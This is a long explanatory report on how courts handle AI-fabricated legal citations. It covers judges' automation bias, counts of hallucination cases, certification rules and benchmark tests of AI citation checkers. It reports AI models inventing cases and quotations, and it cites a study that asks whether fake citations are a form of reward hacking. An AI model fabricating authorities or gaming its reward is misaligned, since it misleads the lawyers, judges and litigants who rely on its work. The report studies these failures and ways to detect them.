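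The examiners knew that AI had written these judgments, because exam rules prevented the researchers from concealing it. Their first impression is more striking because they had good reason to be suspicious. Suspicion could also have lowered the marks, although the examiners said it had not. The researchers describe GPT-4.1's text in their summary as nearly indistinguishable from a professional's. The examiners were less favorable in their detailed comments on the language, finding the vocabulary generally correct but the legal terms imprecise and the argument hard to follow. The familiar layout of a judgment may have impressed them more than the prose did.

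The experts caught the errors, but finding faults was their whole task, and their marking scheme made them assess the legal provisions, the facts and the logic separately from the style. A judge reading a motion has no such scheme and has other motions waiting. The researchers also gave the three judgments to another model, GPT-4o, along with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. It scored them 88, 90 and 85, which suggests that a checklist does not help a reader who applies it superficially.

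The three models date from the first half of 2025. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but their text may also contain fewer visible flaws to alert a reader.

Experts can also prefer AI text when they don't know where it came from. ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds* describes a test in which professors from 14 American law schools wrote 40 questions typical of first-year contract law students. The professors and two Google AI products answered them. In nearly 3,000 blind comparisons, the professors preferred the AI answers 75% of the time. The AI answers may have been better, so the result does not show that the professors were swayed by good prose. To isolate the effect of the prose, researchers would need to give readers the same false citations in a polished brief and a clumsy one, and record which citations they check.

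### Do judges defer to machines?

Much of the research on how real judges respond to automated advice comes from criminal courts. Some American courts use software that scores a defendant's risk of missing a hearing or committing another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the studies of these scores and find no sign that judges rely on them too much.

Their strongest evidence is the first randomised trial in a working court, with a sample of 1,891. Judges made some decisions with a risk score available and others without one. Judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but this doesn't show how much the recommendations influenced them, because they might have made the same decisions anyway. Comparing decisions made with and without the score showed no significant difference in how often judges treated a dangerous defendant as safe or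 a safe one as dangerous. Another study found that the influence of such recommendations on sentencing in Virginia declined over time.

These results count against the idea that judges accept whatever a machine tells them, but they apply to false citations only by analogy. Judges assess defendants' risk every week, with the file and often the defendant in front of them, whereas they may have no opinion about whether an unfamiliar case exists. The review also excludes tools that generate documents. The JudgeGPT experiment in Pakistan involved judges and legal text, but it did not measure whether judges accepted false citations.

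Laboratory experiments with other participants give very different results depending on the task. In one study in the same review, people predicting whether offenders would commit new crimes changed their answers in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a drone warfare simulation in which people classified images as showing civilians or enemy fighters, and a robot then commented on each answer. The robot's comments were random, but when it disagreed, participants usually reversed their answers, even though their first answers had mostly been right.

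Another experiment in the same article comes closest to isolating trust in machines. Participants classified images with guidance that was right only half the time, and the researchers told them it came from either people or AI. Among those who believed it came from AI, participants with a positive view of the technology did worse than those with a less favourable view, but the researchers found no such pattern among those who believed it came from people. If the same is true in chambers, the clerks who are keenest on their AI research tools are the ones whose work most needs a second check. That is an extrapolation, since neither this experiment nor the drone simulation used legal documents.

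In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) ran a trial that comes closer to a clerk's work. They had 127 law students complete legal tasks with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves real documents before it writes. According to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), the finished work contained about as many hallucinations with Vincent AI as with no AI, but more with o1-preview. vLex, the company that sells Vincent AI, quotes a count of 11 hallucinations for o1-preview in *Ready for Primetime*.

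Each of those 11 got past the student who handed in the work. The count does not show how many others the students caught, so it cannot be used to calculate what share they caught. Nor does it show whether they trusted the tool, liked the prose, or ran out of time. The null result for Vincent AI suggests that a better tool can remove much of the danger even if its users are no more careful.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the bias also has causes the provider does not control, such as how an employer organises the work. They add that the bias is hard to prove in many settings because nobody knows what the right decision would have been. This is less of a problem with false citations, since anyone can check whether a case exists.

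### How a draft shapes its editor

A Thomson Reuters article on judges' biases describes a study of 167 federal magistrate judges in which anchoring influenced their decisions, and a later one in which irrelevant numbers skewed damages and sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several more experiments with the same result. The anchor was typically a number, such as a sum of money or a prison term. The legal authorities in a draft could plausibly anchor judges in the same way, but these experiments did not test that.

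In an older study in the same review, judges setting bail said they weighed many factors but appeared to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. This is closer to a judge's use of a draft because the recommendation, like a proposed order, gives the judge a finished answer to accept or change. Still, prosecutors and judges may have agreed because they were looking at the same facts, or because prosecutors had learned what the judges would accept.

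Researchers can measure anchoring separately from automation bias if they ask for an unaided answer first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave percentage estimates, first alone and then with an AI prediction. If *U* is the unaided estimate, *A* the AI's prediction and *F* the final answer, the reliance on the AI is

|*F* − *U*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *U*|)

Suppose a judge would award $10,000 on her own, but awards $16,000 after reading a draft that proposes $20,000. She has moved $6,000 of the $10,000 between her own figure and the draft's, so her reliance is 0.6. This measure doesn't show whether the move improved her award. In the pathology study, researchers counted a case as automation bias only if the pathologist was right without the AI, the AI was wrong, and the pathologist's answer with the AI was also wrong.

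Experiments that ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's would miss a common failure in chambers. A clerk who starts with an AI draft may never research the question herself, so she has no correct answer of her own to abandon. Asking for an independent answer first also prompts people to think in a way that ordinary work does not.

A trial at the University of Minnesota tested how AI drafts affect legal reasoning. About 100 law students worked on an unfamiliar area of property law. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a blog post by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the study, describes the four tasks:

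- a summary of the law from five sources, in 75 minutes, which one group wrote with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other without AI
- a short multiple-choice test without AI or notes
- a memo applying the law to new facts, in 60 minutes, without AI
- a revision of that memo, in 20 minutes, which everyone did with Gemini

According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, students who used AI for the summary wrote better summaries and then also did better on the memo, when nobody had AI. The researchers had predicted that these students would understand the law less well afterwards, but they did not. Starting from an AI draft evidently does not always weaken a person's later judgment, at least over a few hours and with the sources at hand.

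In the revision task, weaker memos often improved, but stronger ones sometimes got worse. The researchers suggest that AI was replacing careful thought in those cases, and a student who accepts a polished but worse version of her own paragraph may well be responding to its fluency. Some of the decline could also be statistical, because a memo that scores unusually well once tends to score lower when graders mark it again, even if its quality has not changed. Every student revised with AI, so the trial had no comparison group that spent the 20 minutes editing without it. These accounts of the trial also don't report how many false citations or quotations the students let through.

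Some edits in court records fit the anchoring explanation. For example, the edits to Deborah Leslie's draft order in *Payne* left every citation in place. But an editor with too little time would also have kept the citations, so the order alone cannot show which explanation is right.

### Trained doubt

Judges may be harder to mislead with fluent text than ordinary readers, because they spend their careers hearing advocates overstate their cases and know that a confident brief may be wrong. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* makes a similar point about lawyers, who are trained to probe ambiguity and challenge answers.

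Some evidence supports this. The judges in the risk-score studies often overruled the software, and Thomson Reuters cites some evidence that judges can correct for a bias if they know about it and want to. Results from students also may not apply to judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave an AI model an experiment that earlier researchers had run with both students and professional judges. In the earlier research, precedent strongly influenced the students and sympathy did not, while the reverse was true of the judges. If that holds more widely, a false precedent might change a judge's decision less often than a student's, though it could still end up in the judge's written reasons.

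But training did not prevent anchoring among the 167 magistrate judges, and Wilner was once a magistrate judge himself. Judges are also used to doubting the wrong thing. They expect an advocate to stretch a case, so they compare the argument with the decision. Until recently, they had little reason to doubt that the decision existed. Doubting the argument still helps if it leads a judge to look up the case, as Wilner did, but not if she decides the argument is sound from the filing alone.

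Encountering fabricated citations may make people check AI answers more carefully. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 380 Indian law students reported how carefully they verified AI answers. Those who had encountered fabricated citations several times averaged 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. This is weak evidence that the experience changed their behavior, since the students were describing their own habits and careful students may find more fabrications because they check more.

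Warnings about AI errors seem to have limited effects. Scientific American describes an experiment in which researchers told students that ChatGPT summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. Students warned about the summaries checked them more often, but the warning about mathematics made no significant difference. Some participants said they already trusted the chatbot's mathematics, and some blamed the time limit. In another experiment, cash rewards and immediate feedback reduced but did not eliminate people's deference to faulty AI. Judges rarely get such feedback, because they may not learn that a citation is false unless someone reports it.

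In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) examines the full set of AI rules in the New York courts and argues that the legal system relies on process in place of evidence. A rule that requires independent review of every AI-assisted filing is not evidence of how many errors the reviewers find.

Judges are trained to doubt what they read, but they probably doubt their own staff least. A judge reads lawyers' briefs skeptically because she knows the lawyers want to win. Her clerk has no side in the case, writes in the style she prefers, and has usually been right before. These are good reasons to trust a well-written draft from the clerk, but she would have them even if nobody had opened the cited cases.

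## How many errors go unnoticed

If a judge, her clerk and both sides all miss a false citation, nothing in the court file shows that they missed it. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the best-known count of AI errors in court, therefore includes only errors that somebody caught. Charlotin made the same point to Hiltzik (2025), in *AI ‘hallucinations’ are a growing problem for the legal profession*, and called the number of undetected cases incalculable.

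### What Charlotin counts

Charlotin started the list in April 2025, when he was teaching law students about the limits of language models and found little data on hallucinations. He adds a matter if a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found, or at least implied, that a party relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough, but he includes some judicial decisions in which the alleged use of AI is unconfirmed. He warns that the list does not cover all fake citations. One entry may concern a single false citation or a dozen.

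The list had 99 cases in May 2025 and 712 by that December, when Bloomberg Government reported that about 90% of the decisions dated from 2025. By June 2026 it had about 1,600 cases from 35 countries (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, The Straits Times, 2026). The latest figure is 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, Robert, 2026).

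The June figures included 1,116 matters from the United States, 173 from Canada and 59 from Britain. Relative to population, Canada had about five times as many as Britain. Canadians may use AI more carelessly, but it is at least as likely that Canadian courts publish more of their decisions or can spot false citations more easily by checking CanLII. Charlotin says his coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information is more accessible there.

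### How an error stays off the list

On 31 March 2026, 17 American court decisions noted suspected hallucinations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons to think such counts are too low: many errors go unnoticed, judges do not mention many of those they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, which rarely publish them where Charlotin could find them.

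A judge who discovers that a cited case does not exist can ignore it and reject the argument for another reason. If she writes only "Denied" in her order, she leaves no record of the discovery. The parties may also settle before she rules, or the lawyer may withdraw the citation after the other side calls.

Errors that lawyers catch before filing are not counted either. The Straits Times describes a Louisiana lawyer whose law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The matter became public only because Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven false or misrepresented quotations in the filing.

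State trial decisions are scarce in the available counts. State courts handle most American civil litigation, but only about 340 of the 1,058 American matters on Charlotin's list in early June 2026 came from them, according to UNC Law Library. The share is even smaller on Westlaw and Lexis, which put a warning on any decision that discusses suspected AI citations. State or territorial courts issued 152 of the 797 such decisions on Westlaw and 216 of the 889 on Lexis.

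These gaps make it risky to turn the count into an error rate. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a blog post by a company that sells software to lawyers, compares about 955 documented American matters with roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, and gets a rate of one in 41,000. Clio concedes that the 955 leaves out errors nobody caught and that the 40 million includes filings written without AI. Many of those cases probably never produced a brief with citations.

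### Why the count rises or falls

The number of new entries depends on four things:

entries = *N* × *e* × *d* × *w*

Here *N* is the number of filings, *e* the share that contain an AI error, *d* the share of those in which somebody notices it, and *w* the share of noticed errors that a judge describes in a decision Charlotin can find. With a million filings, an error in 1% of them, a 20% chance that someone notices and a 50% chance that the judge writes about it, the list grows by 1,000. If people notice twice as many of the errors, it grows by 2,000, even though lawyers and litigants have made no more of them.

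All four probably rose in 2025. Self-represented litigants filed more cases, more people used chatbots, and publicity gave judges a reason to look up citations and to warn others in writing. The increase from 99 to 712 entries in seven months is large, but it doesn't show that errors rose sevenfold. Charlotin had also only just started looking, so some of the early growth came from finding older decisions.

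The count has since begun to fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth, according to Robert. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, and he now thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered". An analysis that has not been peer reviewed gives his explanation some support. It found that the newest models almost never invent academic sources, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. Legal citations may be different, and many people still use older or free models.

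Part of the fall may also disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 entries from before 2026. He had 712 of those in December 2025, so he added about 230 (25%) later, though a few of these will be decisions from the last weeks of the year. The count for the third quarter of 2026 is 19% below the count for the first, and late additions of that size could remove much of the difference if he assigns cases to quarters by decision date.

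British figures have moved the other way. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of confirmed, suspected and disputed incidents in the United Kingdom. It had 76 entries on 3 September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 less than eight weeks later (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). He may have found some older decisions in that time, so the higher total does not prove that British errors are increasing. Lee writes that he was wrong to expect better technology to have largely solved the problem by now.

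A real fall in the count could also be bad news. If AI tools invent fewer cases but misdescribe as many real ones, the remaining errors are harder to notice and *d* goes down. Judges may also tire of writing about false citations, which would lower *w*. Each explanation would need its own evidence:

| Possible cause of a higher count | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| More errors | A random sample of filings contains more of them than an earlier sample checked in the same way |
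| Better detection | Opponents or clerks had already noticed a larger share of the errors in such a sample |
| More willingness to write about errors | Judges mention a larger share of the false citations that parties report to them |

Oliver Roberts has proposed that American courts report every AI-related sanction to the federal courts' Administrative Office, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). This would help count unpublished sanctions, but not errors that judges ignored or never saw.

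### Audits that do not wait for a complaint

Researchers could measure errors directly by checking every citation in a random sample of filings or rulings, whether or not anyone had complained. Nobody appears to have published such an audit for courts since lawyers began using chatbots. The Los Angeles audit of default judgments used a random sample of cases, but it did not look for false citations.

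The studies closest to this question measure how many filings people write with AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, compared with almost none in 2022. It also reports that such figures are fragile, since one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their method on filings from Charlotin's list, so it may miss AI text unlike the text that gets people caught. Cohen-Sasson, using features of writing style, found a smaller net increase of 9.8% in federal complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, and 13.9% in those not written on a standard form.

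Multiplying the share of AI-written filings by the rate at which models invent cases would give the number of errors before anyone checked the drafts. No one knows how many filers check, so the number of errors left in the filings can't be calculated this way.

Science has the kind of audit that courts lack. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes how a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers. The team counted a reference as fabricated if its title was missing from four large databases, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. The researchers applied the same test to every paper, so better detection cannot explain the increase, but they could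 not rule out changes in indexing or more activity by companies that sell fake papers.

Publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers. If someone had built a list like Charlotin's from publishers' responses, it would have included only about 45 of the 2,810 papers. Courts probably do better, because a legal filing, unlike a scientific paper, has an opponent who gains from discrediting it, but nobody knows how much better.

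A similar audit of briefs would need a baseline, since database searches miss some genuine decisions. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) sets one for scientific papers by measuring how many references had no match before language models existed, and attributes only the later excess to AI. Courts could start from the appeal briefs of 2012 to 2021 that Liu and colleagues collected. If, for example, 10% of the citations in those briefs had no match in CourtListener, compared with 12% in similar briefs from 2026, about two citations in a hundred in the newer briefs would be suspect. Someone would still have to look up a sample of the unmatched citations on Westlaw, because AI models also cite more obscure cases, some of which will be real decisions that CourtListener lacks.

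An audit would not need an enormous sample. If 1% of filings contain an invented case, checking 1,000 filings would turn up about ten, which is enough to place the true rate between roughly 0.5% and 1.8%. Finding real cases that are misdescribed would take far more work.

Auditors can also stop checking too early. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automated checker assessed 31,980 citations from several fields. It settled 48.5% of the legal ones after a single lookup and marked 90% of those as real. According to the study, one search may confirm that a case with the cited name exists without confirming the volume and page, so the checker may have accepted some false citations as real.

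### Estimating the errors that two reviewers both miss

Courts could also estimate the number of unnoticed errors by comparing the errors two reviewers find in the same filings. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Take an invented example. Opponents find 60 errors in a set of filings, courts find 50, and 30 of these are the same errors. Courts therefore found 30 of the opponents' 60, or half. If they are equally good at finding all the other errors, their 50 must be half of the total, which makes 100. In general, if the first reviewer finds *a* errors, the second finds *b*, and both find *m* of them, the estimated total is

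*a* × *b* / *m* = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the two found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different errors, so they missed about 20. Chance matters with numbers this small, and the true total could reasonably be from about 85 to 115.

The method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all errors are about equally easy to find. Neither is true in most courts. Suppose the filings contain another 100 errors, all subtle misreadings of real cases that neither reviewer notices. The three counts stay at 60, 50 and 30, and the estimate stays at 100, but the true total is 200 and the reviewers have missed 120. More generally, if both reviewers tend to find the same obvious errors, their large overlap makes the review look more thorough than it was, and the estimate is too low.

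Opponents also tell judges about the errors they find, as Avianca's lawyers did in *Mata*. If courts found 15 of the 30 shared errors only because an opponent pointed them out, courts found 35 errors on their own, and opponents also found 15 of those. The estimate then rises to 60 × 35 / 15 = 140.

The estimate can also be too high. In *Dec*, the invented cases were in a section where the two sides had little to dispute. If opponents skip such sections and clerks read them closely, the two groups will find few of the same errors, which will inflate the estimate. Reviewers who flag genuine citations by mistake will also inflate it.

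Existing records don't include all three numbers. UNC Law Library doesn't give the overlap between Charlotin's, Westlaw's and Lexis's lists, and even if it did, the method would estimate only how many published decisions discuss AI errors. A court could estimate how many errors go unnoticed by having a clerk check a sample of briefs and write down every error she finds before reading the other side's responses. The court could then compare her notes with those responses and have a third person check whether the errors are real.

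### Which errors and cases are likeliest to stay hidden

Most of the errors people catch are invented cases. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes a company's analysis of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented cases and 20% false quotations. In *Legal Research Bench*, AI models with search tools were much more likely to get the law wrong than to fail only because of a bad source. This difference is what one would expect if reviewers catch invented cases but overlook misreadings, although the two sets of figures count different things and many litigants use free chatbots that invent more cases.

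A wrong page number attached to the right case is even harder to notice, and an omitted precedent is probably the hardest of all. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested fourteen configurations of recent AI models on deliberately altered citations. The models found at least 93% of the crude changes, but when only the page was wrong, they found 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. People may do better or worse, but they face the same difficulty, because everything else about the citation is right.

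Whether an error is noticed depends as much on the kind of case as on the kind of error. False citations in the rulings in *Shahid*, the San Diego dog dispute and *Payne* were discovered because the loser appealed. Charlotin lists similar examples from other countries. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's decision that relied on four invented cases and an invented scholarly work. In India, a company director's lawyer told the Supreme Court that most of the precedents in a tribunal's insolvency order could not be verified, and the court asked for a list of the disputed ones.

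Most rulings never get this second reading. In the Pakistani courts of the JudgeGPT experiment, only about 2% of resolved cases led to an appeal. A defendant who never responded to a debt claim may not know there is a judgment to challenge. Judges issue some orders, such as emergency ones, after hearing from only one side. In an uncontested divorce or an agreed settlement, both sides want the judge to sign, so neither has a reason to question the law in the draft. A self-represented litigant who loses over a few hundred dollars may suspect that a citation is false but find that an appeal costs more than the case is worth.

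## Screening filings before a judge reads them

Because so few rulings are reviewed, courts have good reason to catch false citations before a judge relies on them. They can make filers vouch for their citations, or they can check the citations with software.

### Disclosure and certificates

Some American judges require filers to disclose any use of AI, some ban it, and some only warn lawyers to check its output, according to National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026). NY Daily Record (2026) reports that under New York's Part 161, lawyers and parties who plan to use AI must understand its limitations and keep fictitious authorities out of their filings.

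Disclosure could help a clerk decide which filings to check first, but only if the people who file bad citations admit to using AI. The lawyer in *Lnu v. Blanche* repeatedly denied using it. Other lawyers, like some of those who wrote the brief in *Lacey*, don't know AI was involved. As ordinary research products add AI features, honest disclosures will appear on so many filings that they no longer identify the risky ones.

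Early in 2026, two of Florida's circuits, its regional trial courts, introduced rules on disclosing the use of AI and certifying that filers had checked their work. The Florida Bar's *11th and 17th circuits order disclosure, certification of AI use* quotes one order, which required filers to disclose their use of AI on the document itself and certify that they had "independently reviewed and verified" its facts, authorities and citations.

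The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, will have a stricter rule from the start of 2027. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that lawyers and self-represented litigants will have to certify that a person has verified every cited authority and quotation. If they break the rule, the judges can treat the affected argument as waived, strike the document, dismiss the appeal, impose fines, or make the offender pay some of the opponent's legal fees.

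Courts still have to check a signed certificate, because a careless filer can sign one too. Rule 11 already makes every signature in federal court a promise of reasonable inquiry, but that did not stop the lawyers in *Withers*.

A lawyer can also certify honestly but too early. Two partners at a Maryland firm told a federal judge that they had researched their cases on Westlaw and then used a closed AI system to edit the briefs. The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* (2026) reports that the editing introduced false quotations. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) repeats another writer's advice to review everything after drafting and editing, which would have caught these errors.

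### Florida's statewide rule

By the spring of 2026, several Florida circuits had AI orders with different requirements. On 28 May, the Supreme Court of Florida replaced them with one statewide rule in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026). Since 15 June, anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". If that is untrue, a judge can give the signer a chance to respond and then impose anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

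In a separate order, the chief justice barred local courts from setting their own requirements for AI disclosures or certificates. Those courts may still warn people about AI and regulate how their employees use it. On 1 June, Florida's 18th Judicial Circuit withdrew its AI order through *2026 Admin Order 26-24* (2026).

The new sentence in the rule does not mention AI, so a judge can enforce it without working out who or what invented a case. It is also stricter than the promise beside it, in which the signer says there are good grounds for the document only to the best of her "knowledge, information, and belief". The promise about authorities has no such qualification, so a lawyer who honestly trusted a colleague's research has still broken the rule if a case does not exist, although the judge can decide not to punish her.

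The rule's scope is less clear. "Accurately cited" must cover the name, volume and page, but the justices did not explain whether a lawyer breaks the rule by citing a real case that does not support the point. The rule may also not cover proposed orders, which the 18th Circuit's old order specifically mentioned. The state rule applies to signed filings, and a lawyer who emails a draft order to a judge, as the prosecutor in *Payne* did, may not have signed or filed anything.

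### Copies and links

A court can require more than a promise by having filers attach or link to each decision they cite. Attached copies can be fake, however. When Judge Castel ordered copies of the missing cases in *Mata*, the lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had written. A link to an official site or an established database avoids this problem because the clerk opens the decision there herself.

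Some decisions are available only on Westlaw or Lexis, so a filer without a subscription may have no copy to attach, and a clerk can open a link to either database only if her court subscribes. A copy is also of limited use if the reader can't find the relevant passage. Liu and colleagues report that an Ohio federal court warned a lawyer in 2024 that it would "disregard citations to caselaw that are not supported by pinpoint citations". A pinpoint citation saves the reader from searching a 40-page opinion, though she still has to read the cited page.

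### Have these rules reduced errors?

Nobody appears to have measured whether certificates or disclosure rules reduce false citations. National Law Review argues that the patchwork of rules has done little to stop them, and Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* describes judges still issuing AI orders as lawyers go on filing invented cases. But there might have been more false citations without the rules. Damien Charlotin's count has fallen recently, which he attributes to greater awareness and better models. Certificates may have added to that awareness, but nobody can separate their effect from the other causes.

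Researchers could use Florida to test whether requiring certificates reduces citation errors. For several months in 2026, some circuits required certificates and others did not. Researchers could check the citations in random samples of filings from both groups, along with filings from 2025 in case the circuits that adopted certificates already had more errors. They could also check filings from after June to see whether the statewide rule made a further difference.

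Any effect of certification is likely to be smaller for people without lawyers, who accounted for about 60% of the American matters on Charlotin's list in June 2026, according to UNC Law Library. A lawyer who signs a false certificate risks her future work. In May 2026 a Massachusetts judge refused to let the Florida lawyer T. Michael Morgan appear in a case, partly because a federal court in Wyoming had sanctioned him the year before over filings with eight invented cases. Someone who goes to court only once has less reason to worry about being kept out of later cases, and may sign in good faith with no way to check the filing.

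### How a citation checker works

Citation-checking software follows much the same steps as a careful clerk. It extracts each citation from the document, along with any quotation and the claim it is cited to support. It then looks up the citation in a database, searches the decision for the quoted words, and compares the decision with the claim.

Liu and colleagues built a checker that uses an AI model to choose each step. The model can query CourtListener, search the web, open a decision and read parts of it. It also keeps a written record of which citations, quotations and claims it has found correct or false, and which are still pending.

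One brief cited "*Mohawk*, 130 S. Ct. at 608-09" for two short quotations. GPT-5 looked up page 608 and found nothing, then tried page 599, where the Supreme Court's decision in *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* begins. Both quotations were in the decision, but CourtListener's copy had no page numbers, so GPT-5 could not confirm that they were on the cited pages. A person with the printed volume could have checked this in a minute. At its 28th step, GPT-5 found other documents online that gave page numbers, and it ended without flagging the citation.

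Commercial products differ in how many of these steps they perform. CiteSentinel flags cases and statutes that may not exist, and its co-founder told The Daily Record that the company was still developing a way to check whether a case supports the claim. CiteCheck AI confirms that a case exists and matches its citation. Clearbrief goes further and scores how closely each sentence matches its source, according to LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025).

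Clearbrief's founder also says her product cannot hallucinate, because it follows fixed rules and writes no text. ABA Journal describes a rival, Benchly's Beyond Assure, that also uses rules. Such a tool will not invent a case, but it can overlook a false citation or flag a genuine one. These accounts come mostly from the sellers, and none includes an independent measure of accuracy.

Lawyers seem more eager to use such tools on their opponents' filings than on their own. CiteSentinel's co-founder asked colleagues about the idea, and nearly all said they did not need it for their own briefs but would use it to check the other side's. If they do, checking an opponent's filings will take much less work.

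### Tests with planted errors

The best public evidence on accuracy comes from LePhantomCite, a test of 1,300 short excerpts that Liu and colleagues released in June 2026. They took 1,000 of the excerpts from federal appeal briefs written before chatbots and planted errors in half of those. The other 300 contain AI-written descriptions, mostly wrong, of what real cases held. They ran the models on 390 of the 1,300 excerpts.

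With search tools, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, and 40.8% of the passages it flagged were really wrong. Without the tools it found only 58.2%. Claude Code, Anthropic's own software for running its models on long tasks, found 62.8% with the Opus 4.8 model, but 76.1% of its flags were right. Recall varied greatly by type of error:

| Type of error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
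|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Case name mismatch | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Incorrect pincite | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Verbatim misquote | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Content misrepresentation | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |

The perfect scores for invented cases probably overstate the software's ability. The researchers created these citations by inventing the names of law reports, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*, and adding random numbers. Real hallucinations usually name a real series. The false *Taylor v. Hott* citation led to a page inside a real decision, so a checker would have to notice that the names did not match. Judging by the percentages, the test also included only about 30 invented citations, so GPT-5's true rate could be nearer 90%.

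The planted misquotations, however, may be harder to detect than many real ones. The researchers swapped one or two words for synonyms, whereas the fabricated quotations in *Noland* and *Fletcher* were often whole sentences that appear nowhere in the cited decisions.

GPT-5 missed some errors because it ran out of steps. The researchers allowed 30 steps per excerpt, and GPT-5 had reached that limit in 36.7% of its misses. It wasted some steps by repeating an identical citation lookup, which it did in 39.7% of excerpts. Another 30.6% of the misses came from unreliable behaviour, such as stopping before it had checked every citation.

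Those problems would be worse in a full brief. The typical excerpt has two citations, and GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. At that pace, a brief with 30 citations would take around 230 steps. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations.

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and both companies have released newer models than the ones in the test. Nobody appears to have published LePhantomCite results for anything newer than Opus 4.8. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a free checker, Mellea-LRC, that its makers ran on 26 real court filings with false citations. It takes about eight minutes per document and can use models small enough to run on a laptop, but the announcement does not include how many of the false citations the checker found.

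### False alarms

False alarms, in which a checker flags a genuine citation, often occur because the database is incomplete. The test excerpts contained 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener search did not find, many of them Westlaw or Lexis numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these citations as false, GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and Claude Code flagged 10.9%.

The better models checked other sources before deciding whether a citation was real. When a search of CourtListener did not turn up *Walters v. Benedict College*, GPT-5 searched the web, found a federal court document that cited the same case and number, and correctly accepted the citation. That worked for a brief written before chatbots, but relying on another court document is riskier now that some court orders cite invented cases.

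Claude Code often searched for the decision's content instead of its Westlaw or Lexis number. This avoids false alarms but can let a real case cited with the wrong number pass. That may help explain why Claude Code missed about one in six name mismatches.

Checkers can also be more careful about what they report. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* classifies a legal citation that CourtListener could not match as "unverifiable" rather than fabricated. A clerk who sees that label knows to try Westlaw before accusing anyone of fabrication.

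Even a fairly accurate tool will raise mostly false alarms if few citations are false. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 citations are false, and that a tool catches 84% of those but also flags 10% of the genuine ones. It correctly flags about 17 false citations and wrongly flags 98 genuine ones. That makes 115 flags, of which about one in seven is right. The same tool does very differently when false citations are rarer or more common:

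| False citations per 1,000 | Total flags | Correct flags | False citations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 104 | 4 | 1 |
| 20 | 115 | 17 | 3 |
| 200 | 248 | 168 | 32 |

LePhantomCite's precision figures would therefore not carry over to ordinary filings. About a quarter of its citations contain an error, probably a far higher share than in most courts. If the test excerpts have the same mix, GPT-5's results imply that it wrongly flagged around 40% of genuine citations, and Claude Code about 6%. These estimates are rough because the test counts flagged passages rather than citations, but they suggest that a checker with GPT-5's recall would raise many more false alarms than in the example.

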